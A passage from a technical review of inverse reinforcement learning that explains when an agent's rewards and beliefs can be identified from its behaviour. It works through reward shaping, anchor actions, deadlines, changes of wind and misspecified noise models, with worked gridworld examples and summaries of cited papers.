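The learner can put any beliefs b into this formula and get a reward under which an agent with those beliefs behaves exactly as observed. If V stays the same, replacing p by b changes the inferred reward by

β Σ (p(s'|s, a) − b(s'|s, a)) V(s')

On the cliff grid, an agent that correctly believes the wind coefficient is 0.7 expects to lose about 60 on each step that it starts beside a cliff cell. An agent that believed the grid was calm would behave much the same if it disliked standing there by 0.95 × 60, or 57. The learner can't distinguish the two agents by watching them walk in this wind. It could if it built a fence along the cliff and told both agents about it, because the first would then walk along the edge while the second would still stay away.

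*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how the confusion arises in an algorithm that estimates rewards and beliefs together. To make the expert's actions more probable, the algorithm raises the rewards they lead to and changes the believed transition probabilities so that those actions seem to lead to better states. Without a further constraint, according to the paper, the algorithm can't distinguish a truly high reward from false optimism about what an action will do.

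Economists often supply the constraint by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe the aim of structural estimation as inferring the discount factor, rewards and beliefs that produced the behaviour. Under rational expectations, the learner can estimate the beliefs from recorded moves, as long as the records distinguish gusts from choices, and then only has to infer the preferences. The assumption is reasonable for someone like Harold Zurcher, who had twenty years to learn how buses wear out, but less plausible for a beginner or anyone who has to judge the chance of a rare disaster.

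Assuming rational expectations can help a learner who has few records. A careful agent seldom goes where movement is difficult, so its walks contain little direct evidence about those places. But if the agent's beliefs are correct, its avoidance of those places is also evidence about them. Herman and colleagues use this idea in a method that estimates rewards and transition probabilities together. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than causal entropy IRL to predict the agent's walks well, and it also did better when they applied the estimates to a second satellite image.

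The general method represents the reward, the agent's beliefs about transition probabilities and the actual probabilities separately. In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the agent's beliefs were correct. The results therefore show that assuming rational expectations helps when the assumption is true, but not that a learner can detect mistaken beliefs. The reward also had only two weights, one for brightness and one for the goal. A learner that allowed a separate reward for every cell and action could have explained the same detours in many more ways.

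### Learning beliefs from known goals

The opposite constraint is to know the reward and infer the beliefs, which is natural in games. Rawat and Rust give chess as an example of a known reward, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Similarly, a professional tennis player who keeps serving to one side presumably wants to win and doesn't care about that side of the court for its own sake. The habit is therefore evidence of where the player thinks the opponent is weak, and an observer can check that belief against how often serves to each side win the point.

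Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use known goals as a first step towards unknown ones:

1. Watch a person attempt several tasks whose rewards the learner knows.
2. Find the beliefs about transitions that make the person's actions most probable, assuming softmax choices and the soft Bellman equation.
3. Hold those beliefs fixed and infer the reward on a new task.

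One known task isn't enough, because a learner that only sees someone head for one target can explain every action by assuming the person believes that all actions lead straight there. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the actions in all of them. (Watching one agent in several environments can narrow down the reward in a similar way.) Reddy and colleagues also try limiting the beliefs to next states that some real action could reach. This amounts to assuming that the person has confused one action with another, and it helps in some cases.

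Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid with simulated users whose controls were mixed up. A user might press "left" and move down without learning that the button works this way. An ordinary learner is given the buttons' true effects, so it infers that this user seems to want to go down. Causal entropy IRL failed to find the true reward when it assumed that users understood their controls, but succeeded when it used the beliefs from the first two steps. A third learner, which estimated rewards and beliefs together using a variant of the method from Herman and colleagues, did better than chance but much worse than the learner trained on known goals. Reddy and colleagues connect this to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann on why preferences and rationality cannot both be deduced from a policy.

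The order of the steps clearly matters here, but the test favoured the learner. Each user confused the buttons in the same way in every cell, so the learner could pool evidence from the whole grid. When Reddy and colleagues let the confusion vary from cell to cell, the users' beliefs became much harder to learn. They also simulated a user who steers a moving point as if it had no inertia and keeps overshooting the target. The algorithm correctly inferred from 49 known targets that this user ignored inertia.

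Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. A learner who assumed they understood the game might have inferred that they liked crashing. Reddy and colleagues knew the goal, so they looked for a version of the game's physics that made more sense of the players' actions. The version they found ran more slowly than the real game.

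They used this version to build an assistant. For each key press, it worked out what the player expected to happen and chose the real action that came closest. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Without the assistant, the game had carried out every key press exactly, so the low initial score probably reflects what the players expected their key presses to achieve.

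Reddy and colleagues take the players' success as a sign that the inferred beliefs were accurate. This is fairly weak evidence, because the assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might help any beginner. A comparison with an assistant that slowed the craft without using the inferred beliefs would have been more convincing. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that the players may have known how fast the game was but been unable to plan that quickly, in which case they would have played as if the game were slower without believing it. This difference may not matter for an assistant, but it would matter for someone trying to improve the players' landings by explaining the physics to them.

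### Steady noise and noise that grows with effort

Wind doesn't always change the best plan, even when the agent knows about it. The standard exception comes from continuous control, where the agent chooses how hard to push instead of picking one of five moves. In a linear-quadratic problem, the next state is a linear function of the present state and the push, plus noise, and the agent minimises costs that grow with the square of the error and the square of the effort. (Control theorists write costs where IRL researchers write rewards.)

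Suppose an arm is at distance x from its target, and the agent gives it a single push u. The arm ends up at

x + u + vξ + cεu

where ξ and ε are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The term vξ is steady noise, which is equally strong whatever the agent does. The term cεu grows with the push, as errors in human movement do. If the agent pays the square of the final distance plus ru² for effort, its expected cost is

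(x + u)² + v² + c²u² + ru²

Steady noise adds v² to the cost of every possible push, so it can't affect which push is best. That is the difference from the cliff grid, where the extra expected loss depends on where the agent stands. The best push is

u = −x/(1 + r + c²)

A learner who ignores steady noise can still infer the right effort cost, r, from the pushes, but one who ignores noise that grows with the size of the push will infer r + c². For example, suppose r is 0.03 and c is 0.3. The agent pushes the arm 89 per cent of the way to the target, whereas with only steady noise it would push it 97 per cent of the way. The learner mistakes this caution for reluctance to make an effort and infers an effort cost of 0.12, four times the true one.

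The same holds over many steps. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) gives the equations for an agent that also has to estimate its position from imperfect senses. If all the noise is steady, its strength affects how the agent estimates its position and the cost it expects, but not how it responds to a given estimate. Noise that grows with the push also affects the response, and it enters the equation for the response in the same place as the effort cost.

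Schultheis and colleagues measured how much this matters in a simulated reaching task. The agent moved one joint towards a target, with penalties for effort and for any speed or acceleration left at the end. The learner inferred all three penalties from 100 movements. Its error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027 when it modelled the growing noise, 1.766 when it left that noise out, and 0.702 when it assumed steady noise of the right average size. If these are natural logarithms, the inferred penalties were typically wrong by about 3 per cent, a factor of 6 and a factor of 2, respectively.

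The third learner was given information a real experimenter wouldn't have, since calculating the average noise in advance requires knowing the true costs. Its error was still about 26 times that of the learner with the right kind of noise, so knowing the average amount of noise isn't enough.

Unlike a false belief about the wind, this kind of noise is visible in the spread of repeated movements. If someone makes many short and long reaches, steady noise scatters the two equally, while growing noise scatters the long ones more. Schultheis and colleagues took the form and strength of the noise as given, arguing that movement researchers often have good models of both. They fitted their method to recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets, and the inferred costs produced simulated movements much like the real ones. This resemblance is encouraging, but it can't confirm the costs. In the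 example of the single push, a learner who attributed all the caution to effort would have predicted the same average push.

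## What stays unknown when the noise model is right, and which data settle it

Suppose the learner's noise model is right, and the agent has preference shocks of a known scale σ. The learner also knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and has watched the agent long enough to know every choice probability exactly. The learner still can't work out the reward function. The five-by-five grid has 125 rewards but only 100 free choice probabilities, a difference of one for each cell.

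The missing numbers are the agent's values V(s). The policy says nothing about them, so the learner can put any function v in their place and still get a reward that fits:

r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s'|s, a) v(s')

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means choosing any function h of the state and changing the reward to

r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s'|s, a) h(s') − h(s)

The agent gets extra reward for going to a state where h is high, then loses the same amount, after discounting, on the next step.

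Shaping leaves the softmax policy unchanged. Suppose Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for r, and try Q(s, a) − h(s) as the solution for r'. Every action in state s loses the same h(s), so the log-sum also falls by h(s), and the new value of the state is V(s) − h(s). The right-hand side of the equation becomes

r(s, a) + β Σ p(s'|s, a) h(s') − h(s) + β Σ p(s'|s, a) [V(s') − h(s')] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

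which is the solution we tried. The equation has only one solution, so these are the action values for r'. They differ from the old ones by the same amount for every action in a state, and softmax ignores such differences.

Conversely, any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by a shaping term. If their value functions are V and v, subtracting one reward formula from the other leaves that term, with h = V − v.

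This ambiguity is harmless for many predictions. If a government adds a tax of known size, the learner adjusts r' by the same amounts as it would adjust r, so the two still differ only by shaping. The same is true if an option is removed. The learner therefore predicts the response to either change correctly without knowing which reward is true. Its predictions can be wrong when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, because the shaping term depends on their old values.

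### A locked door

An agent lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. It doesn't care about anything, so all its rewards are 0 and it moves half the time. Take σ = 1 and β = 0.95, and shape the reward with h = 0 in A and h = 2 in B:

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 1.9 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.1 |
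| Move from B to A | 0 | −2 |

Both columns predict that the agent moves half the time. If somebody then locks the door from A to B, trying to move leaves the agent in A. The agent still tries the door half the time, but a learner with the shaped reward predicts that it will try 87 per cent of the time, because that reward still gives 1.9 for each attempt and the −0.1 and −2 that used to follow no longer do.

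Other changes also separate the two rewards, some of them only slightly:

| Change | Chance of choosing to move from A, true reward | Chance of choosing to move from A, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Gusts, wind coefficient 0.9 | 50% | 55% |
| Gusts, wind coefficient 0.7 | 50% | 64% |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 50% | 71% |
| Door locked | 50% | 87% |
| Last step before a deadline | 50% | 87% |

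This shaping adds an error of 1.9 to the apparent appeal of a locked door whatever the true rewards are, not just when the agent is indifferent.

Rewarding the agent for arriving in B, rather than for trying to go there, would have done no harm, because trying a locked door wouldn't earn the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping of this kind leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. But while the door works, trying and arriving always go together, so the agent's behaviour can't show whether it values trying or arriving.

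### Anchor actions

Economists often fill the gap with an anchor action, one whose reward they know or assume in every state. Call it a₀. The reward formula for a₀ rearranges to

v(s) − β Σ p(s'|s, a₀) v(s') = r(s, a₀) − σ log π(a₀|s)

Each state gives one such equation and one unknown, v(s), and because β is below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. Substituting that solution into the formula gives the reward of every other action, with no unknown constant left over. Economists usually credit this result to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, which builds on the Hotz-Miller inversion.

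Suppose the learner knows that staying has a reward of 0 in both rooms. The right-hand side is then log 2, or 0.69, in both rooms, so v is 13.86 in both. The reward for moving is therefore also 0, and the learner has found the true reward.

If the true reward for staying in B were −0.1 per step, the shaped column would be the correct one. A learner that still set the anchor to 0 would infer rewards of zero throughout and predict 50 per cent for the locked door, where the right answer is 87 per cent. An error of 0.1 in the anchor produces an error of 1.9 in the reward for moving to B, because an agent that stays in B incurs the 0.1 penalty again at every step.

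On O'Briant's grid, setting the reward for staying to 0 would be a bad mistake, because the agent likes staying in the centre best. The learner would conclude that the agent doesn't mind where it is and enjoys certain moves. The inferred reward for each move would be 19 times the difference between the true rewards of the two cells, or 0.95 for stepping from a side cell to the centre.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

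A safer assumption on that grid is that the reward depends on the cell and not on the action. This leaves 25 unknown rewards instead of 125. Two actions in the same cell then pay the same now, so any difference in how often the agent takes them must come from where they lead. On a calm grid, if a leads to cell x and b to cell y,

σ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = β [v(x) − v(y)]

Two states are linked if the agent can choose between them in a single step from some state, or if a chain of such choices connects them. The learner can compare the values of linked states. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, when each move has only one possible result, a state-only reward is identified up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. O'Briant's grid meets this condition because the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, which links each cell to its neighbours.

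An agent's choices on a chessboard may not determine its reward function. Suppose the agent has to move one square at every step, and opposite edges join up so that it never hits a wall. It then alternates between black and white squares whatever it does. With a discount factor of β = 0.95, the learner could add 1 to the reward of every black square and subtract 1.05 from the reward of every white one without changing any of the agent's predicted choices.

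The data can also contradict the assumption. In the cell left of the centre, the log ratio of stepping right to staying depends on v(centre) − v(left). In the centre, the log ratio of stepping left to staying depends on the same difference with the opposite sign, so the two log ratios should add up to zero. If the agent finds walking tiresome, both are lower than they would be under the assumption, and their sum is negative.

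### Deadlines

An agent that knows when its task will end gives the learner another way to tell reward functions apart, even if rewards depend on actions. At the last step there is no future to plan for, so the choice frequencies reflect immediate rewards alone. Shaping adds a bonus for moving from A to B that later steps normally cancel, but no steps follow the last one. An agent with the shaped reward would therefore tend to move from A to B just before the deadline, as the 87 per cent in the table shows.

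The agent's choices at the last step give the differences in reward between actions within each state, and its choices at earlier steps relate the states to one another. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) work out when this is enough to find the rewards, for an agent whose actions have deterministic results and whose rewards don't change over time. They first show that the learner can always find the total reward of each complete walk, up to a constant, from how often the agent takes it. The learner can then find the reward of each action by solving linear equations, if there are enough different walks.

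Their condition concerns a graph with one point for each state-action pair, and an arrow from one pair to another if the second can follow the first. Suppose every point can be reached from every other by following arrows. Then some deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop in the graph. Equivalently, there is a starting point from which the agent can reach every point in exactly t steps, for some number t. Any deadline of at least 2t steps is then late enough.

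The condition is easy to meet, because an action that keeps the agent in place creates a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's preferences that they should build a maze where the mouse can sit still.

The method requires a lot of data because the agent behaves differently at each step and the learner needs a separate policy for each. O'Briant's ten-step walks wouldn't work because the agent plans as if it will walk forever, even though the recording stops after ten steps.

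### A second environment

A learner that observes the same agent in two environments gets two formulas for the same reward. On the grid, setting them equal gives 125 equations with 50 unknown values, 25 for each environment. One unknown always remains, because the learner can add the same constant to every reward.

Whether the equations determine everything else depends on how different the environments are. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test. It uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a. Each block has I − β₁P_a for the first environment beside I − β₂P_a for the second, with P_a holding each environment's own transition probabilities. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 49, one less than its number of columns. (The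 rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others.) With three environments, the matrix has 75 columns and the required rank is 74.

*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already proved an equivalent result, with a condition that is harder to check, and illustrated it with a simulation of ten states and five actions. Given a single policy, the program found rewards that reproduced the agent's behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When it was also given the policy of an agent with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, it found the true rewards up to a constant from each of six random starting points. Rolland and colleagues checked their rank condition on 100 random problems with 18 states, and all of them met the condition.

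Agents that differ only in patience can therefore be enough if their environment meets the same condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable from a single agent. O'Briant's calm grid meets this condition, but the chessboard does not.

If the learner watches two people instead of one person twice, it has to assume that they want the same things. This assumption is strong but testable, because with 125 equations and 50 unknowns, two people with different rewards will usually produce equations with no solution.

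### A change of wind

Few learners can lock doors or change how patient an agent is, but some conditions, such as the weather, change without intervention. Rolland and colleagues simulate an agent on a ten-by-ten grid in two environments. A move takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell 40 per cent of the time in one environment and 20 per cent in the other. The rank test succeeds, and the program recovers the reward up to a constant.

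This isn't a lucky feature of their grid. Let D_a be the calm transition table for action a, and let M be the table for a gust, which is the same whatever the agent chose. With wind coefficients w₁ and w₂, suppose a false reward fits the agent's behaviour in both winds. It must differ from the true reward by shaping with some function x in the first wind and by shaping with some function y in the second, and the two changes must be equal:

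x − β[w₁D_a + (1 − w₁)M]x = y − β[w₂D_a + (1 − w₂)M]y

This has to hold for every action. Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for another removes M and leaves w₁(D_a − D_b)x = w₂(D_a − D_b)y. If all the cells are linked, w₁x and w₂y can then differ only by a constant. Putting this back into the equation removes D_a, and as long as w₁ and w₂ are different, what remains is

x = βMx + constant

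Since M takes averages and β is below 1, only a constant x satisfies this, so the false reward is the true one plus a constant. The result holds for any two different winds, provided neither is so strong that the agent's choices make no difference.

In practice the winds need to differ a lot. In the two rooms, a change from calm to a coefficient of 0.7 separates the true reward from the shaped one by the usual two standard errors after about 50 visits to A. A change from calm to 0.9 takes about 450 visits. The agent also has to know about the new wind and plan for it, and the record has to show what the agent chose, not only where it ended up.

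Rolland and colleagues found that wind can make the reward harder to identify if the agent knows the wind's direction before each move. In another simulation, the agent has this knowledge, so the direction is part of the state, and no number of experts can identify the reward. The agent might like a north wind for its own sake, but it can't control the wind, so this preference would never affect its choices. A learner that gets the preference wrong will therefore still predict the choices correctly. Once the learner had data from four experts who had faced different mixtures of wind, a fifth would have added nothing, and the inferred reward gave the right policy for a mixture that none of them had faced.

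They found the same thing in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The firm's behaviour in two environments wasn't enough to identify its reward, but it was enough to predict its investments when productivity became much more volatile. When the learner also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, it could recover all three weights exactly.

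For an agent that only slips, a change of wind adds inequalities instead of equations, and the useful observation is the wind at which the agent changes its choice. On the cliff grid, a single wind narrowed the penalty for falling to between 830 and 1,270. By the same rough calculation, the agent would still go for the 100 at a coefficient of 0.65 if the penalty is at most about 1,030, and would give it up at 0.64 if the penalty is at least about 990. Seeing both choices would therefore narrow the penalty to between about 990 and 1,030.

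### Environments designed by the learner

Amin and Singh take this idea as far as it will go. Their learner can set the transition probabilities as it likes, and it watches an agent that makes no errors and whose reward depends only on the state. It proceeds as follows:

1. Pair off the cells, and let the agent choose in each one between staying there and moving to the partner cell. One environment tests all the pairs at once and rules out half the candidates for the best cell. Repeat until one cell is left, and find the worst cell in the same way.
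2. In every other cell, offer a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best cell or the worst.
3. Adjust the odds of each gamble, halving the range of possible answers each time, until the agent is close to indifferent.

For a 25-cell grid and an accuracy of 1 per cent of the range of rewards, this takes fewer than 20 environments. In a cell beside O'Briant's centre, the agent would refuse a 97 per cent chance of the centre and accept a 98 per cent chance, which puts the cell's reward between 0.94 and 0.96. None of O'Briant's estimators could find this reward reliably in the wind. The method would still work if the agent made slips that it planned for, because how often it takes the wrong option doesn't change the odds at which both options are equally good. The learner would only need to watch long enough to see which option the agent intended.

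Amin and Singh call such control over an agent's world unrealistic. They also consider a learner that can only choose from a fixed list of environments, such as mazes with different walls. The learner can follow a simple rule and always pick the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They prove that this rule needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan. In their ten-by-ten mazes, one cell has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Even the best single-maze method they tried got the reward of at least one cell wrong by more than 5.

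### Assuming that the reward is simple

Some learners have neither an anchor nor a second environment, so they must rely on assumptions about what rewards are usually like. They need these assumptions most when the agent's preferences change over time, because each step may then have its own reward function. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers two such assumptions for an agent with a deadline. One is that the reward seldom changes, and the other is that it always combines the same few features, in proportions that may vary.

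Under the first assumption, their algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards. It extends a period for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour, then starts a new period. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. But the rewards may still be wrong, because several reward functions may explain the same period equally well, and the algorithm picks one of them.

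Assuming few features makes the problem harder, so the method uses a standard approximation. On a five-by-five windy grid where the rewards for a home cell and a water cell varied over time, the program found both features. The inferred rewards also predicted behaviour almost as well as the true ones after the experimenters added walls or hard-to-leave cells.

Finding the changes in reward took a lot of data. In a test with five changes over 50 steps, the algorithm found all five every time from 8 million walks, an average of 4.8 from 4 million, and only 1.1 from 200,000. With less data, more behaviour is compatible with an unchanging reward, so an algorithm designed to keep the number of changes low reports too few.

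Every formula in this part of the subject uses the logarithm of an estimated choice probability, and Shehab and colleagues also give a bound on the error in that logarithm. For an action that the agent takes 6 per cent of the time, the bound requires about 62,000 visits to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is cautious, as the usual normal approximation suggests about 6,000. Later steps can magnify the error. If staying put is the anchor on a calm grid and β is 0.95, an error of 0.1 in the logarithm of its frequency becomes an error of 2σ in the value of the cell.

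### The noise scale again

None of these remedies determines σ. The theorems for softmax agents all assume σ is known, and without it, data from a second environment determine only r/σ, up to a constant. Amin and Singh's agent has no shocks, but their method does not determine the unit of reward.

An anchor alone doesn't determine σ, even if its known rewards are in dollars, because solving for v uses all of those rewards and can be done for any σ. If the anchor's rewards aren't all zero, a wrong σ can also distort the relative sizes of the other rewards.

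Combining the remedies works. Suppose the learner has used two winds to estimate every reward in units of σ, up to a constant, and also knows that the centre pays $2 more than an ordinary cell. If the estimated difference is 1, then σ is $2. Any known, nonzero difference between two rewards is enough. If the learner watches two agents whose noise scales differ, it can usually use the extra equations to find the ratio of the two scales, but it still needs a known difference in reward to find either scale.

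## What happens when the noise model is wrong

Any learner's model of the noise will be at least slightly wrong, so it helps to know which mistakes are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works this out for three common behavioural models. It defines a behavioural model as a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The agent has a true reward R and follows a rule g, but the learner assumes a rule f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R' for which f(R') equals the observed policy g(R). Assuming the wrong rule is harmless if R' is always equivalent to R.

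Two rewards can be equivalent in a weak sense, if they have the same optimal policies, or in a strict sense, if they rank all policies in the same order. A learner needs the full ranking when it can't reach an optimal policy and has to choose among the others. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

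They also require that f can produce every policy that g produces, so that the learner never sees behaviour it thinks impossible. The test for a harmless mistake is then simple. The learner can safely assume f if the real agent always behaves as an f-agent with some equivalent reward would. The results for the three models are:

| Learner's model | Wrong models that preserve the optimal policies | Wrong models that preserve the ranking of all policies |
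|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational (softmax on ordinary Q) | Those in which the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | Those that differ only in the noise scale |
| Maximum causal entropy (softmax on soft Q) | No simple description | Those that differ only in the noise scale |

### Uniform slips and the Boltzmann model

An agent that slips uniformly meets the condition in the middle row if every state has a single best action, because whatever its slip rate, it takes that action most often and every other action sometimes. If two actions tie for best, the agent also has to split its intended actions evenly between them. Otherwise the learner will infer that the one the agent favours is better.

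The intended actions must also be optimal under the transition probabilities that the learner uses. On the cliff grid, they aren't optimal if the agent plans for its slips but the learner assumes calm transitions. The learner then infers a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

Even when a wrong noise model leaves the optimal policies unchanged, it distorts the ranking of the others. In the five-action example, always choosing B is worth 1.9, while choosing A 1 per cent of the time and C otherwise is worth 0.02. But the softmax learner rates the second policy higher, because it has inferred that B is no better than C and that A is 2.54 better than either.

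The maximum causal entropy learner can get even the optimal policy wrong. Up to shaping, the reward it infers is log π(a|s), the log of the estimated policy. If every state has a single best action, the intended action gets −0.27 everywhere and the others get −2.81, so the intended policy comes out optimal. In a state with two tied best actions, however, each is chosen 41 per cent of the time and gets −0.89. Suppose the agent's best move leads to a room where it will always have two tied best actions, and an inferior move leads to a room where it will always have one. With β = 0.95, the inferred rewards add up to −17.2 for the best move and −8.0 for the inferior one, so the inferior move comes out optimal. This happens because agents in the learner's model value having several good options, so value that actually comes from the reward is attributed to the options. Since ties are common on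 grids, this could easily happen in practice.

(O'Briant's nested fixed point algorithm falls outside these theorems, because no choice of three payoffs can reproduce the slips exactly. Its stable false estimate for the side cells shows what can happen there.)

There is a general reason why both softmax models tolerate a wrong noise scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if a model is continuous (small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy) and its policy doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, then its policy doesn't depend on the reward at all. Shrinking a reward towards zero never changes such a model's policy, so by continuity every reward leads to the same policy as a reward of zero. A slipping agent's policy doesn't depend on scale either, and it can depend on the reward only because it is discontinuous.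 B's share jumps from 6 to 76 per cent as B's reward rises past A's.

### How large the error can be

Equivalence is all or nothing, so a reward that is slightly off counts the same as one that is completely wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards:

1. For each reward, consider all the versions that differ from it by shaping or by moving reward between the results of an action. Take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
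2. Divide it by its length, so that only its direction remains.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the five-action example, the distance between the true reward and the one a softmax learner infers from the slips is 0.43. The slip rate affects only the length of the inferred reward, which the second step removes. By this measure, the learner's error is therefore the same whether the agent slips on 0.1 per cent of its choices or 30 per cent.

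Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model can guarantee that a small error in the observed policy leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. For example, a softmax agent with σ = 1 and rewards of 0.001 for A and 0 for B chooses A 50.025 per cent of the time, and swapping the rewards lowers this to 49.975 per cent. An error of a twentieth of a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, and the distance is then 1. This may seem less alarming because such an agent has almost nothing at stake. But excluding agents with small rewards doesn't restore the guarantee, because a reward can consist of a large shaping term, which has no effect on behaviour, plus a tiny real preference.

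Errors in the discount factor are more worrying. In 2022, Skalse and Abate showed that a learner with the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities may get the optimal policies wrong, but they presumed that a nearly correct value would give a nearly correct reward. In the later paper, Skalse and Abate prove that there is no such guarantee. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. (They describe 0.5 as nearly perpendicular, though it is an angle of 60 degrees. Perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart.)

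For example, suppose an agent moves between two rooms, A and B, with a discount factor of 0.95, and the learner assumes 0.94. The learner can add any shaping term to its estimate without changing its predictions, so let h be 0 in A and −1,000 in B. The resulting gains and losses cancel at the learner's discount factor, but at the agent's they leave 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends in B. The inferred reward therefore makes B the better room at the agent's discount factor, unless the agent prefers A by more than 10 a step. An error a tenth as large would have the same effect if h were −10,000 in B.

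Wrong transition probabilities leave a similar remainder. If p are the true probabilities and b the learner's, it is

β Σ (b(s'|s, a) − p(s'|s, a)) h(s')

so the problem also affects a learner that puts the wind coefficient at 0.69 when it is really 0.7.

These examples depend on very large rewards that nearly cancel, which few people would consider plausible. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might remove some of the negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed. A mild restriction isn't enough to detect small differences in reward. If h can't exceed 10 in size, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can still leave an error of up to 0.1 per step, twice the difference between the centre of O'Briant's grid and the cells beside it.

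### When the learner has only a few numbers to find

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, mostly because they set the learner an easier problem. They assume that the reward depends on unknown parameters θ, and that the data would determine these uniquely if the learner had the right model. With only one or two parameters, the learned reward usually can't differ from the true one by a large shaping term.

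One measure of the model's error is the KL divergence D, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the true and assumed probabilities of the person's actions. Even when D is small, the learner can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they prefer high or low numbers. People who prefer low numbers might also have a quirk that makes them unusually fond of numbers very close to 0.9. If that range is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, so D stays small. But if the recorded choice is 0.9, a learner that doesn't know about the quirk will conclude that the person prefers high numbers.

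Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. They exclude these cases by assuming "strong log-concavity". Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter rises, an action's probability can't increase again once it has started to fall, and the logarithm of that probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2D/c.

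Uniform slips violate this assumption. As the reward changes, the probability of each action stays flat and then jumps, so there is no positive c and the bound doesn't apply. It can also be very loose where it does apply. For an agent with false beliefs about the transition probabilities, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

2nR/(1 − β)² × (largest error in the probabilities)

where n is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and the error for each state and action adds up the differences over all next states. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and β = 0.95, the multiplier is 4,000. An error of 0.01 then allows D to reach 40, at which the learner would consider the person's actual behaviour all but impossible.

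Their experiments are more encouraging than this bound. In three gridworlds, a simulated person tries to reach a goal with an unknown reward θ while avoiding lava. On the way, the person can settle for a waypoint with a reward of 1. Moves go in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimate this risk and others are short-sighted, but the learner assumes they have neither flaw. In all three gridworlds, small errors in the learner's model led to small errors in its estimate of θ.

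Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, where θ was the position of the landing pad. They recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The learner's model mixed a near-optimal player with this imitation in varying proportions, and the learner located the pad more accurately as the imitation's share grew. The result supports further work on models of people, but adding more of the imitation brings the model closer to the right one by design, and a researcher improving a model of human behaviour has no such guarantee. The learner also had to find only one number, so these experiments don't contradict the theorems about unrestricted rewards.

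Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared distance between rewards. By this measure, a reward and ten times that reward can be far apart although they express the same preferences, and two tiny rewards that express opposite preferences are close together. The objection is good in general but matters less for Hong and colleagues' experiments, where θ is a position or is measured against a waypoint with a known reward.

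### Biases that help and biases that mislead

A learner with the right model may learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this by simulating people who each departed from the standard formula for V in one way. Some were too optimistic, for example, and others were short-sighted, loss-averse or noisy. The noisy ones chose by softmax and valued each state at the average Q of the actions they would take, so they planned for their own errors without benefiting from them.

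Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried an unknown reward with four possible levels, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The learner was given the person's bias and its strength, along with up to 30 steps of behaviour, and computed the exact probability of each candidate. For every bias except loss aversion, the learner did better in at least one setting than it did with a rational person. Optimism was the most informative, followed by a belief that the environment is more random than it is, and then softmax noise.

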